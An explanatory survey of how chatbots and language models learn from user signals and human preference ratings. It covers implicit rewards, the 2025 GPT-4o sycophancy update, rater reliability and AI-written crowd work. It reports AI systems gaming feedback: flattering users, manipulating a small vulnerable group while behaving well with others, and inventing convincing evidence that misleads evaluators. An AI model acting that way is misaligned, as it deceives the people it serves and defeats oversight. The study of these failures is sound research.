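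*The Bottleneck Simulator* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) reports how the policies did with real users in three tests, which collected about 3,000 scores in total. The table shows those scores beside the average crowd label of the replies each policy chose.

| Policy | Crowd label | Users' score, test 1 | Users' score, test 2 | Users' score, test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 2.25 | 2.86 | not tested | not tested |
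| Trained on crowd labels | 2.63 | 2.80 | not tested | not tested |
| Crowd labels, then users' scores | 2.61 | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Crowd labels, then simulator | 2.64 | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.06 |

The policy trained on the crowd's labels was clearly better than the hand-written rules when judged by those labels. Real users scored the two about equally, with a margin of error of about 0.2 on each score. Choosing individual replies that the crowd found appropriate did not produce conversations that users liked better.

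In the first test, the policy trained in the simulator did significantly better than the others. In the second, it scored lower than the policy trained on users' scores, and in the third, the two scored about the same. The tests therefore do not show which kind of feedback is better.

### Computing rewards from the transcript

A research group at the MIT Media Lab tried to replace scores with signs of enjoyment in what users typed. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots on a website and recorded 14,232 exchanges with users. Users could vote any reply up or down by clicking an arrow beside it.

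The researchers computed the rewards after the conversations had ended, so they could try many definitions of a good reply on the same transcripts. Most of the rewards depended on the user:

- For sentiment, a program trained on tweets predicted which of 64 emojis would suit the user's message, and the researchers gave each emoji a positive or negative weight.
- For laughter, they counted how often "ha" appeared in the user's message.
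- For engagement, they counted the words the user typed and the number of turns in the conversation.

They also rewarded replies that were similar in meaning to what the user had said, and replies that asked questions. A question word earned half a point and a question mark another half. The combined reward was a weighted sum, with each part counting for 12 to 16 percent.

A chatbot can earn the reward for asking questions without any help from the user. One version, trained only to maximise the combined reward, asked a question in every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and made each reply as long as the program allowed.

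### The penalty for leaving the starting point

This chatbot had learned entirely from recorded conversations and could not try out new replies on people. A learner in this position has to estimate the value of replies that don't appear in the records. Some of these estimates will be far too high by chance, and a learner that always picks the reply with the highest estimate will pick those. If it could try such a reply in a real conversation, it would correct the estimate using the person's reaction.

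Jaques and colleagues limited the problem with a penalty for moving away from the original language model, which had learned from film dialogue and Reddit how people normally talk. For each word, training maximised:

reward ÷ c + log(p) − log(π)

Here p is the probability that the original model would choose the word, and π is the probability that the model in training would choose it. If training makes a word much more likely, log(p) − log(π) becomes strongly negative, which acts as a penalty. A larger c makes the reward count less against this penalty, and the researchers set c to 2.

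If we treat a whole reply as a single choice, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward ÷ c) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose c is 2, a dull reply has a probability of 90 percent and a reward of 0, and a friendly one has a probability of 10 percent and a reward of 2. Training raises the friendly reply's probability to 23 percent. A nonsensical reply with a reward of 4 but an original probability of one in a million rises only to about six in a million, whereas without the penalty the policy would always choose it.

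The researchers also made the estimates of future reward more cautious by computing each one five times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and using the lowest result.

Ninety Mechanical Turk workers then talked to the chatbots and rated each on five seven-point scales, including fluency and empathy, so the highest possible total was 35. Chatbots trained with the penalty averaged between 14.0 and 14.7, and those trained without it between 10.6 and 11.9. The chatbots trained with the penalty used normal sentences and became more polite and cheerful, presumably because users in the recordings had responded well to this.

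### Two versions of the comparison with votes

Jaques and colleagues trained a separate chatbot on each signal to find out which signals were most useful. The chatbot trained on users' sentiment got the highest rating, while the one trained on votes came sixth of eight. The researchers concluded that implicit signals are a more scalable way to learn what people like. They had told users to vote, but users voted too rarely to provide a good training signal.

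*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a revised version of the study, used a simpler starting model and 45,179 exchanges. Its 80 new raters had to talk to each chatbot for at least six turns instead of three. The table compares total ratings in the two versions.

| What the chatbot learned from | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 18.59 | 16.03 |
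| Avoiding repetition | not tested | 15.48 |
| Users' sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Users' votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| Users' laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |

In the 2020 version, votes did about as well as sentiment. The margin of error on each total is about two points, so even the 2.4-point gap in 2019 is only weak evidence that votes are worse. The later paper still describes implicit signals as outperforming votes. This is true of the chatbot that learned to avoid repetition, but repetition is a property of the chatbot's own text, not a reaction from the user.

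The table's first row matters more, because in both versions people preferred the original model to every chatbot trained on a reward. The 2019 paper mentions only in a footnote that training had not improved the quality ratings, and the figure of 18.59 appeared a year later, in the appendix to the revised version. Users did write more positive messages to the trained chatbots, as intended. But the chatbots also repeated themselves more, and raters marked them down for it. Jaques and colleagues suggest that with so little data the chatbots had settled on a narrow range of replies that had once earned high rewards. They accept that their rewards left out much of what makes a conversation good.

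The researchers also used votes to choose rewards for the 2020 version. They computed 30 possible rewards and kept those that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Conversation length, which had counted towards the reward in 2019, failed this test. Explicit votes can therefore show which implicit signals are worth using, even when there are too few votes to train a chatbot.

### Asking what the chatbot should have said

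Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, trained a program to recognise dissatisfaction from examples, rather than choosing signs such as sentiment or laughter in advance. Crowd workers chatted with a bot and rated each of its replies from 1 to 5. The program then learned to predict, from the user's next message, whether the user was dissatisfied (a rating of 1) or satisfied (3 or more). A message such as "What are you talking about?" is a fairly clear sign of dissatisfaction.

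With 1,000 examples, the program caught 84 percent of the replies that had dissatisfied users, and 84 percent of its alarms were correct. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had discarded the replies rated 2, which are the hardest to classify. Checking for typical complaints from a list gave alarms that were correct 91 percent of the time but caught only 27 percent of the bad replies. The researchers also tried having the bot ask for help whenever it was unsure which reply to choose. This worked poorly, since the bot may be unsure only about which of several equally good replies to pick.

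When the program detected that a user was dissatisfied, the bot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" About half of the answers were lines the bot could have used word for word. Others were instructions, such as to answer the question about having children. The bot learned to predict these answers and to imitate what users said in conversations that were going well.

The researchers tested whether the bot could pick the correct reply out of 20. A bot trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation did so 30.3 percent of the time, and 39.7 percent after also learning from 60,000 corrections and 60,000 messages from satisfied users. The improvement was smaller for a bot that started with 131,000 human examples, from 44.7 to 46.3 percent. Corrections were about three times as useful as ordinary messages, which makes sense because each one addressed a mistake the bot had made.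 Imitating its own replies made the bot worse, even when it used only those that seemed to satisfy users.

All of these users were crowd workers, paid to chat and to answer the bot's question. Members of the public might simply leave.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By 2025, OpenAI was using clicks from ChatGPT's users in training. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could be a safety risk for people who were mentally unwell or emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

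OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, came out on 29 April. It confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models how to behave, and blames the update on too much attention to short-term feedback. According to OpenAI, the company had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025), a software blogger, called this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the much more detailed one that followed on 2 May.

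According to the fuller explanation, as summarised in DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had added a reward based on the clicks, and this weakened the influence of its other reward models. As an invented example, suppose the existing reward models give 3 points to an honest but unwelcome answer and 2 to a flattering one. If a new reward adds 1 point for the honest answer and 3 for the flattering one, the totals are 4 and 5. Training now favours the flattering answer, although the older reward models still score the honest one higher.

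OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. Its standard evaluations found nothing wrong. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, users liked the new version. The company went ahead because of these good results. But the model had learned to win users' immediate reactions, so a test based on those reactions was unlikely to reveal the problem.

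OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice they liked at the time, but less when they go on enjoying the flattery.

### Finding the users who are easiest to sway

Flattery that reaches everyone is easy to notice, and users complained about GPT-4o's flattery within days. Williams and Carroll (2024) had already described a less visible form of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that imitated practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback.

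In some experiments, only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Spot checks could easily miss this, because a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

This is the worst case of an error that a system can learn to exploit. These models learned which people would reward bad behaviour, whereas the Cambridge telephone system might have learned that smooth but incomplete calls got good ratings. Williams and Carroll also warn that two obvious remedies, further safety training and using another language model to filter out bad replies, are less promising than they may seem.

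The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers chose in advance that some would reward manipulation, so the results cannot show how common such manipulation is in real products. They do show that a small number of such users is enough for a model to learn it. A model trained on human feedback can also learn to mislead paid raters.

### Reading preferences from the mouse and the eyes

Later research has looked for signals users give unintentionally. Chang and colleagues list studies that improved language models using people's edits to a model's text, their replies in longer conversations, and what they click or copy. In June 2026, Chang and colleagues added mouse and eye movements to these signals.

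They recruited Mechanical Turk workers, who chose Wikipedia topics they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions on each. In about half of the 1,336 tasks, two language models answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. In the rest, the worker scored a single model's answers. Ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and estimated from the webcam where the worker was looking.

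The researchers began with workers who had Amazon's "Master" label. They later admitted others with an approval rate of at least 97 percent and 10,000 approved tasks. They still had to exclude 24 of the 83 workers, mostly for writing weak summaries of their conversations. The excluded workers had done only 9.4 percent of the tasks, so keeping them would have done limited damage. The remaining data depend heavily on a few people, since 27 workers completed 80 percent of all tasks.

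People tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. Mouse activity showed this mainly for long answers, which workers had to scroll through. With short answers, workers often read without moving the mouse.

The researchers then tried to predict which of two answers a worker had chosen. Reward models given only the text were right about 55 percent of the time, little better than guessing, because all the answers came from capable models and few contained obvious errors. Adding mouse and eye movements raised accuracy to 64 percent. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers had picked the 50 most useful measurements using the same answers they later tested on. Without that step, accuracy was 61 percent.

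Finally, they used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, used a scale from 1 to 10 to score the small models' answers from before and after the training.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of predictions | Average gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | not applicable | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Eyes, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
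| Mouse and eyes | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse, without eyes | 63% | 0.35 |

The mouse data alone led to nearly three times the gain from text. Adding the eye data reduced the gain, probably because the reward model had learned some of the noise in the webcam estimates. The models trained on mouse data wrote shorter answers than before, although training to produce answers that people read for longer might be expected to encourage padding.

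Surprisingly, predictions from the mouse were more useful than the workers' own choices. The training method may partly explain this, because the predictions came with a level of confidence that let the researchers give more weight to clear preferences, and the workers' choices between two answers did not. The experiment therefore does not show that mouse movements reveal people's preferences better than asking them does. The gains are also small, and an AI judge measured them. In a smaller check, human annotators also preferred the answers of models trained on mouse and eye data to those from before the training, but they agreed only weakly with one another.

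The workers had consented to the recording. The researchers kept no video and removed workers' identities before publishing the data. They warn that their results may encourage companies to track users' mouse or eye movements without permission. Eye tracking requires access to a camera, but a website can record mouse movements and scrolling without special equipment, even when users choose not to rate answers.

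## Human preference ratings for language models, 2017 to 2026

Few users rate a chatbot's answers, so developers who needed tens of thousands of ratings mostly hired people to provide them. The procedure they used, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developed through experiments with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily put into a formula, such as a backflip.

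Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips of one to two seconds each, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds. A reward model learned from these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the policy learned from the reward model. Meanwhile, the contractors kept comparing newer clips. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

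Raters had to keep comparing clips during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Presumably the early clips didn't show this behavior, so raters had no chance to reject it.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula makes a wrong choice almost impossible when one clip is far better than the other, but people press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that contractors answered at random 10 percent of the time:

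probability that B beats A = 0.9 × Bradley-Terry probability + 0.05

If the reward model scores clip B five points above clip A and a contractor chooses A, the training loss for that choice is 5.0 under the plain formula and 2.9 under the formula that allows for mistakes. The allowance keeps the loss from exceeding 3.0, so a single mistake cannot change the scores much. The same allowance applied to every contractor, however careful.

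### Forty screened contractors

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used the procedure to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows written instructions. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, choosing applicants who did well on a test of their ability to spot harmful text and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. They then trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

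The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36. But each answer appears in eight of those 36, so the comparisons are far from independent, and a reward model trained on them in shuffled order overfitted after one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. Finally, they trained the policy against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in the MIT chatbot experiments.

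Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what those customers wanted. At one stage the contractors also judged whether answers were potentially harmful. The researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, from the same two companies but without the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so there is no sign that screening made people judge more alike. If there were no ties and either answer was equally likely to win, these rates correspond to a Krippendorff's alpha of roughly 0.45 and 0.55, both below the usual minimum of 0.667. Ouyang and colleagues call their rates quite high for such a complex task and cite a rate of 73 percent among the researchers on an earlier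 summarisation project.

Developers have since added other kinds of raters. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues write in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that companies use such votes to evaluate, train and advertise their models, although the voters are often anonymous, untrained and quick. Developers also rely more on answers that a program can check and on feedback from other AI models. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that this may make human feedback less important, but describe preference ratings as still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

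### Treating disagreement as error

An agreement rate of 72.6 percent may simply mean that raters make mistakes. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

This gives a p of 0.84, so each rater would be wrong about one time in six. But the agreement rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes and people split 84 to 16 on every pair of answers. Developers should try to find the right answer if they think the disagreement comes from mistakes, but there is no single right answer if the raters want different things.

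Researchers who see disagreement as error often add a reliability parameter for each rater to the preference formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give the usual version:

probability that B beats A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (score of B − score of A)))

With a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If B scores one point more than A, a rater with a β of 3 will choose B 95 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a β of 1 and 55 percent for a β of 0.2. If the reward model learns each person's β along with the scores, choices by someone whose β is close to zero hardly affect the scores. Doubling every β and halving every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so developers have to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average β to 1.

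A single reliability score β for each rater is crude, because a rater may judge recipes well and computer code badly. Liu and colleagues describe models in which β varies with the type of prompt or depends on the rater's background. They also describe ways of using β to choose which rater to ask about each comparison, since a reliable rater's answer is more useful when the two texts are close in quality.

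In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, published in July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues instead revive the Dawid and Skene model. They estimate a confusion matrix for each rater with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or they are tied. A rater's reliability is the probability of giving the right label, averaged across the three possible true labels. A rater who guessed would score 0.33.

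In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, some of them experts in the subject, the raters' average reliability was 0.646. Most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a low score is often poor evidence of how careful the person was. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its raters. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list in place of an identity, and the six positions scored between 0.479 and 0.699. These scores may not describe any individual, since several people could have supplied the ratings in one position.

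The method uses the estimates twice. It first infers the most probable label for each comparison and discards the ones it considers ties. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight according to how far reliable raters agree:

agreement = 1 + q × log₂(q) + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

weight = (tanh(agreement) + 1) ÷ 2

Here q is one answer's share of the vote, with reliable raters counting for more and votes for a tie left out. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off towards 1. If five equally reliable raters are unanimous, agreement is 1 and the weight is 0.88. If they split three to two, agreement is only 0.03, but the weight is 0.51, more than half that of the unanimous comparison.

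Huang and colleagues added this to DPO (direct preference optimization) and two variants, SimPO and IPO, all of which learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of wins after training on MultiPref. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for the judge's tendency to favor long answers.

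| Method and model | AlpacaEval, standard | AlpacaEval, with reliability | Arena-Hard, standard | Arena-Hard, with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama 3 8B | 35.6 | 38.3 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 | 52.0 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| SimPO, Llama 3 8B | 60.5 | 63.3 | 36.1 | 37.6 |
| SimPO, Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1 | 80.1 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| IPO, Llama 3 8B | 42.0 | 42.9 | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| IPO, Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 80.9 |

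Counting both datasets and the uncorrected AlpacaEval scores, 32 of 36 results improved, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. The other four fell by about one point or less. Some of the largest gains came where standard training had made the model much worse. On HelpSteer2, SimPO reduced Llama's uncorrected win rate from 31.6 percent to 12.3, and using the reliability estimates brought it back only to 25.6.

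Most of the benefit seems to come from the inferred labels. DPO with the weights but without the inferred labels did no better overall than standard DPO. The inferred labels also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12 to 29 percent, which changed how much data remained. A much simpler remedy, discarding the comparisons that raters had felt least confident about, achieved about half of the DPO gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth of the gain on AlpacaEval.

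### Treating disagreement as a difference between people

Such a method may discard as ties some comparisons on which people want different things. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined 100 random comparisons with conflicting ratings from each of two datasets and sorted them by the cause of the conflict. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes.

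Many disagreements between raters were about length or layout. Raters as a group tend to favour long answers, but individuals often wanted different amounts of detail. Other disagreements arose because the answers suited people with different backgrounds or goals, and some because the request was a matter of taste. Raters also disagreed about refusals, whether the model declined for safety reasons or said it was unable to help, and could disagree even when both answers were refusals.

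In these cases a low β can reflect unusual taste instead of carelessness, as can a low competence score in MACE. Someone who consistently prefers short answers when most raters like long ones may even get a negative β. Averaging can also serve a minority of users badly. Suppose 60 percent of people want a short answer to a question and 40 percent want a detailed one. A reward model fitted to their choices will score the short answer 0.41 points higher, which correctly describes the average, and more ratings would only make that estimate more precise. A policy that always picks the higher score will give everyone the short answer, so 40 percent of users will always get the one they like less.

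To study how raters differ, researchers need to know who gave each rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers, including samples that matched the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data for experiments on personalised training, reports that the workers came from 75 countries and that each national sample had 300 people.

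Participants first described themselves, their values and, in two to five sentences, how they thought an AI system should behave. They then talked with language models, often about controversial subjects. Each participant wrote an opening prompt and rated replies from up to four models by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants didn't see. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest, and at each later turn they rated two of its replies. Every score is linked to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it.

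With such profiles, a reward model can predict different scores for the same reply from different readers. Liu and colleagues point out that developers must then choose whether to estimate the average preference of a population, the preference of a group or that of one person. Developers cannot make this choice on statistical grounds. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, which made the conversations more realistic but meant that two people rarely rated the same text. A difference between their scores may therefore reflect what they asked about as well as what they value.

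### Answers that express no preference

Researchers assume that each rater has a preference, whether they treat disagreement between raters as error or as a real difference. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption, drawing on survey research that goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people also form preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, more people choose a treatment when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

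Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories. The examples are scores that one PRISM participant gave to the same reply on different occasions.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | An ordinary reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or count it for less |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot, which depends on what stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask better questions and interpret the answers cautiously |
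| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Correct the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Researchers cannot tell from a single rating which category it belongs to, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, or show two responses in the opposite order. They can also check whether a rater takes a coherent position across several questions about the same value. The score on each of the first three tests is the share of repeated items that the rater answers the same way, or within about 15 points on a 100-point scale.

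If a rater's answer changes when a question is repeated, that suggests a non-attitude, meaning the rater has no real opinion, and if it changes when the question is reworded, that suggests a preference constructed while answering. None of the tests can detect whether raters understand the question differently from one another. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently, and researchers would learn more from interviews than from repeating questions.

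The evidence that non-attitudes are common in RLHF data is weaker than the examples suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for similar items rated by the same person, and found score differences of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. But 70 of those 136 pairs had the same prompt and different replies, which may deserve different scores. An appendix gives a different count for the same similarity threshold, 43,933 pairs, of which 55 percent were inconsistent. Only 44 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference.

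They cite as evidence for their categories that all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and the like were classified as non-attitudes. This is partly circular, because they had used the type of content to decide on the category. A simpler explanation for some of the swings may be that PRISM participants saw several replies at once when they opened a conversation, so a plain greeting could have scored 10 beside warmer replies and 100 beside worse ones.

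A second dataset, PluriHarms, shows how much wording matters. It has 100 people's scores for the harmfulness of prompts, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A person's scores for the two versions differed by 15 points or less in 71 percent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater might reasonably have found one version more sinister.

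Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved the average score by 13.2 points. Their detailed results support a smaller effect, because the 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by half that, or 6.6 points. In simulations with panels of five, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panel came only from the more consistent half and on 11 when it came only from the less consistent half. They do not explain how these counts produce 18.6 percent.

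The measure of inconsistency behind these figures is also questionable. It compares how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so someone who scores three of them 20, 60 and 90 may be making careful distinctions and still look less consistent than someone who gives all three a 95. Strict raters have little room to vary near the top of the scale, which may partly explain why the consistent raters were also the strict ones.

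Inattention could also explain many of the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and that they depend on the content and wording of the question. They also found that age, education, politics and other personal characteristics hardly predict who will contradict themselves, so developers cannot screen for inconsistency in advance.

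Liu and colleagues concede that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and they do not want developers to abandon RLHF. They give an example from PRISM. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office, and GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, and there is little reason to doubt that the participant would choose it again.

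This concession may apply to much of the data used to train language models, because most of it consists of comparisons. The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms comes from 100-point scales. A person whose scores drift upwards between sessions can still prefer the same reply each time, so unstable scores do not prove that comparisons are unstable. The argument is most convincing for questions about values, such as how harmful or how politically neutral an answer is. Even there, Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering or weighting ratings by consistency would produce a better reward model.

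Measuring how stable ratings are would not cost much. For a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The researchers recommend at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, so that raters don't remember their answers, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater.

### Wrong answers that raters approve

A careful rater who consistently prefers correct answers can still choose a wrong one because it is hard to check. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common. In one task, a language model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000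 tokens (words or parts of words). They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run the program and write tests for it.

For each task, the evaluators judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the model got wrong both times.

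| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the models had become hardly any more accurate. The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. The trained models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied on their own tests, all of which a wrong program could pass.

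A majority vote would not have helped, as with the Cambridge telephone callers, who also missed more failures as the system improved. At the rates in the table's first row, a majority of five independent evaluators would have approved 33 percent of wrong answers before RLHF and 77 percent after.

It is less clear that ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the training with the original code and found that it cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and found that the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the passage. The language model therefore usually could not work out the right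 answer, and the reward models could not check it. By the end of the rerun, the language model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with complete passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50 in the original study. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy barely rose above chance, but unlike the original model's, it did not fall as the reward increased. Missing information therefore explains why the original model failed to learn the right answers, but the cuts alone do not explain why it got worse at the task while earning more reward.

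The original researchers defended the design as realistic because people with little time cannot check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper never mentions these restrictions and that a developer would treat them as faults. They did not repeat the human evaluations or either of the other two versions. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

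The results from the human evaluators still stand. Evaluators given three minutes were more easily misled by a model trained to please a judge that could not check its answers. It has not been shown how often this happens when the model and the judge have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues consider the danger plausible, especially for future models, and accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading systems in practice.

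Supplying the full passage helps only when the judge can find the answer in it. For harder tasks, Wen and colleagues list ways language models could help human raters: breaking a task into smaller parts, writing tests for a program, criticising an answer, or having two models argue opposite sides. As of 2024, researchers had tried most of these methods only on ordinary mistakes, not on the subtle ones that mislead people.

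## AI-written answers and the closure of Mechanical Turk, 2023 to 2026

Language models may help people rate difficult answers, but crowd workers can also use them to avoid the work. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone paid to write a short text online could paste the instructions into it and submit its output.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often workers submitted AI-written answers in one Mechanical Turk task. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers condensed abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words, for a dollar each, a task that is laborious for people but easy for ChatGPT. Workers on the platform had summarised the same abstracts for a study published in 2019, which gave the researchers 128 summaries certain to have been written by people. They generated another 320 with ChatGPT and trained a classifier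 to distinguish them from the human ones. It correctly classified about 99 percent of summaries it had not seen. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

The classifier gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of being AI-written. The probability was above 50 percent for 21 of them (46 percent) and above 98 percent for 15 (33 percent). The published estimate of 33 to 46 percent therefore comes from using two different thresholds. Sampling error adds more uncertainty than the choice of threshold, because with so few summaries the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 20 and 61 percent.

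The researchers had also recorded keystrokes, and used them to check the classifier. Only five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is a weak test, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still label five in a row correctly 13 percent of the time. Pasting alone doesn't show that a worker used a model, because many workers pasted phrases from the abstract they were summarising. Thirteen pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract are better evidence. The classifier flagged ten of them, and those workers had presumably pasted model-written text.

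### Asking workers not to use a model

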